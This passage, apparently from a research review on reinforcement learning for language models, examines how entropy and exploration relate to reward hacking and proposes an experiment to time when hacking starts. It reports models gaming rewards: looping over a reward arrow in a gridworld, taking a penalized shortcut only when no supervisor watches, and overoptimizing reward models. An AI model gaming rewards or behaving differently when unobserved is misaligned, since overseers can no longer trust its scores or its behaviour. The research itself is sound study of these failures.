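| Same, with entropy kept within a range | 27.18 | 36.67 | 62.65 | 42.17 |

The ordinary top-20% mask improved the average by only 1.6 points, in single runs. The largest gain came from adding a penalty that keeps the entropy of the selected tokens from rising or falling too far. The team argues that choosing the right tokens isn't enough, because the model can still become too certain at them. For the mask alone, the comparison reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the mask delayed the collapse.

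The result is also weak evidence about rare exploits. Majority voting rewards agreement from the first step, so the model doesn't have to discover anything unusual. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studied a similarly accessible exploit, with a reward based on the model's own token entropy instead of on tests. Responses collapsed to short ones at temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. A moderate change in temperature makes little difference when a model can reach an exploit this easily.

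### When more exploration might prevent exploits

The worked example treats exploits as rare and honest attempts as common, but exploits can be the common ones and honest attempts rare. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to move through small text-based grids. Each grid gives the model a visible reward, and the two that allow exploits also have a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted.

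In one of these grids, Boat Race, the model should complete laps of a track but earns reward for stepping onto arrows. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters earned about 22 points of visible reward, while the hidden score ended near 0 out of about 50. In the other grid, Absent Supervisor, a shortcut carries a visible penalty only when a supervisor is present. The models found the shortcut immediately and never discovered the safe route.

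Çağatan and Zhao tried to fix this with an entropy bonus. A coefficient of 0.01 left the exploits in place, and a coefficient of 0.1 made the output incoherent. They conclude that varying individual tokens doesn't produce the sustained commitment to another route that the task requires. The incoherence at 0.1 is consistent with Wang and colleagues' objection to uniform bonuses. But the two coefficients are a factor of ten apart, and neither setting targets forking tokens, so the experiment doesn't rule out a more selective method.

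Better exploration could help only if the honest strategy earns more visible reward than the exploit. In Boat Race, a much larger model that completed laps without this training earned about 24 points of visible reward, slightly more than the 22 from the exploit. If one rollout in a group of four earned 24 and the others 22, GRPO would give it an advantage of 1.73, so training would reinforce laps if the model ever sampled them. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more than the safe route whenever the supervisor is away, so training would still favor the shortcut in those episodes even if the model found the safe route.

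A test with prompts supports this distinction. When Çağatan and Zhao told the model to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move, it explored more at first in Absent Supervisor. Once it encountered the shortcut, it still settled on the same exploit, but later than before. More exploration can thus reduce hacking when the honest strategy earns more reward but is hard to find, although it can't correct a reward function that scores the exploit higher.

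### Entropy and hacking with learned rewards

Experiments with reward models test whether higher entropy protects against hacking, though they are less directly relevant to RLVR. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize posts, and compared an entropy bonus with the more usual KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its starting version. They looked for overoptimization, where the score from the reward model rises but the summaries get worse.

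The entropy bonus didn't reliably prevent overoptimization. Entropy fell in the stable runs and rose in the runs that overoptimized. At a low learning rate, the 1-billion-parameter model was stable with the bonus, but it did about as well without it. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized at every setting of the bonus. Çağatan and Akgün explain that a KL penalty pulls a drifting model back toward its starting point, whereas an entropy bonus gives it more reward for unlikely responses and so doesn't pull it back.

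They also reversed the sign of the bonus, rewarding the model for low entropy. This prevented overoptimization in the smallest model at a learning rate where the normal bonus had failed, but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. They ran each setting only once. The results are a good reason not to rely on high entropy as a safeguard, but they don't show that low entropy is safer.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that low entropy makes hacking worse. They trained three versions of Qwen3-14B on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, each with a different penalty for moving away from the original model. They then trained each version on grade-school math, using the average score from three small reward models as the reward. To measure hacking damage, they divided this score and actual accuracy by their starting values, then added up how far the score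 exceeded accuracy.

| Strength of the initial penalty | Hacking damage | Start of hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | Latest |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | Middle |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | Earliest |

They argue that the strongest penalty reduced the model's entropy, leaving it fewer ways to improve honestly. But the three versions had almost the same entropy before the second stage, between 0.81 and 0.82. During that stage, entropy rose slightly in the most damaged version and fell slightly in the least damaged one. The derivation in the paper's appendix also contradicts this explanation, because it has entropy increasing with the penalty.

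Even the ranking is uncertain, because the same setting also controlled a penalty in the second stage, so the three runs differed in more than their starting point. Three unrelated results would also fall in this order one time in six. The damage measure is unstable too. The gap for the weakest penalty was about −3 million, probably because one of the starting values was close to zero. *Pessimism's Paradox* therefore provides almost no evidence about entropy, although it is a useful warning that staying close to an earlier model doesn't guarantee less hacking.

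The argument that exploration finds more exploits is mainly arithmetic, and it holds for exploits that start out rare. The gridworlds show that the argument doesn't apply when the exploit is the first thing the model tries. We can't infer from either how an entropy mask would affect a real exploit, because a mask mainly changes what training reinforces.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

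A direct test would train the same starting model on the same programming problems, which share a loophole, under four conditions: updating all tokens, the 20% with the highest entropy, the other 80%, and a random 20%. Each condition should use the same set of random seeds. The model should write a chain of thought, because without one an exploit could begin only in the code. A secure checker would label exploits without affecting the reward.

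The researchers would record the step with the first exploit, the hacking onset, and the accuracy of honest attempts. Timing matters more than the final rate. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), models received a planted bonus for using the word "absolutely". Models that reasoned before answering exploited it sooner than models that didn't, but a comparison of final rates would have missed this because both kinds used the word in nearly all responses by step 100.

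The time to the first exploit will be informative only if the exploit is rare enough. A mask has no effect on the first batch, and an exploit that occurs in 0.16% of rollouts would appear within about three steps on average in every condition. If an exploit occurred only once in several hundred thousand rollouts, the runs would have time to diverge before it first appeared.

Onset should distinguish the main explanations:

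| What mainly drives the spread | Top 20% by entropy | Bottom 80% | Random 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct updates at uncertain tokens | About as early as with all tokens | Much later | Later |
| Direct updates at confident tokens | Much later | About as early as with all tokens | Later |
| Shared parameters and later tokens | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Failure of honest attempts | Later if honest accuracy improves | Earlier | Depends on honest accuracy |

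The random mask controls for the number of tokens updated. It would keep the crucial token of the one-token exploit in about one rollout in five, and each step of the four-choice exploit equally often. If training on the top 20% of tokens by entropy delayed hacking only as much as training on a random 20%, the delay would probably come from updating on fewer tokens rather than from their entropy.

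The last row of the table could make the others harder to interpret. Training on the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy hurts honest performance, so that run might hack early even if exploits begin at uncertain tokens. Adding problems with no correct solution would help, because the exploit would be the only way to pass them in any condition.

Chance is another difficulty, since onset varied a lot between random seeds in the runs by Deng and colleagues. Ten seeds per condition would mean 40 runs, which could reveal a large delay but not a small one. That is far fewer runs than their study used, although each run would take more compute with a chain of thought.

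The same setup could test selective temperature while updating all tokens. One condition would use temperature 1 throughout, another would use 1.5 at the top 20% of tokens by entropy, and a third would use 1.5 at a random 20%. Zhuang and colleagues got better and more stable results when the update used the same temperatures as the sampling, so the experiment should do the same. If exploits depend on several choices at uncertain tokens, they should appear sooner in the second condition. If they depend on one rare token at a confident position, they should appear sooner in the third, unless the added errors ruin the rest of the response.
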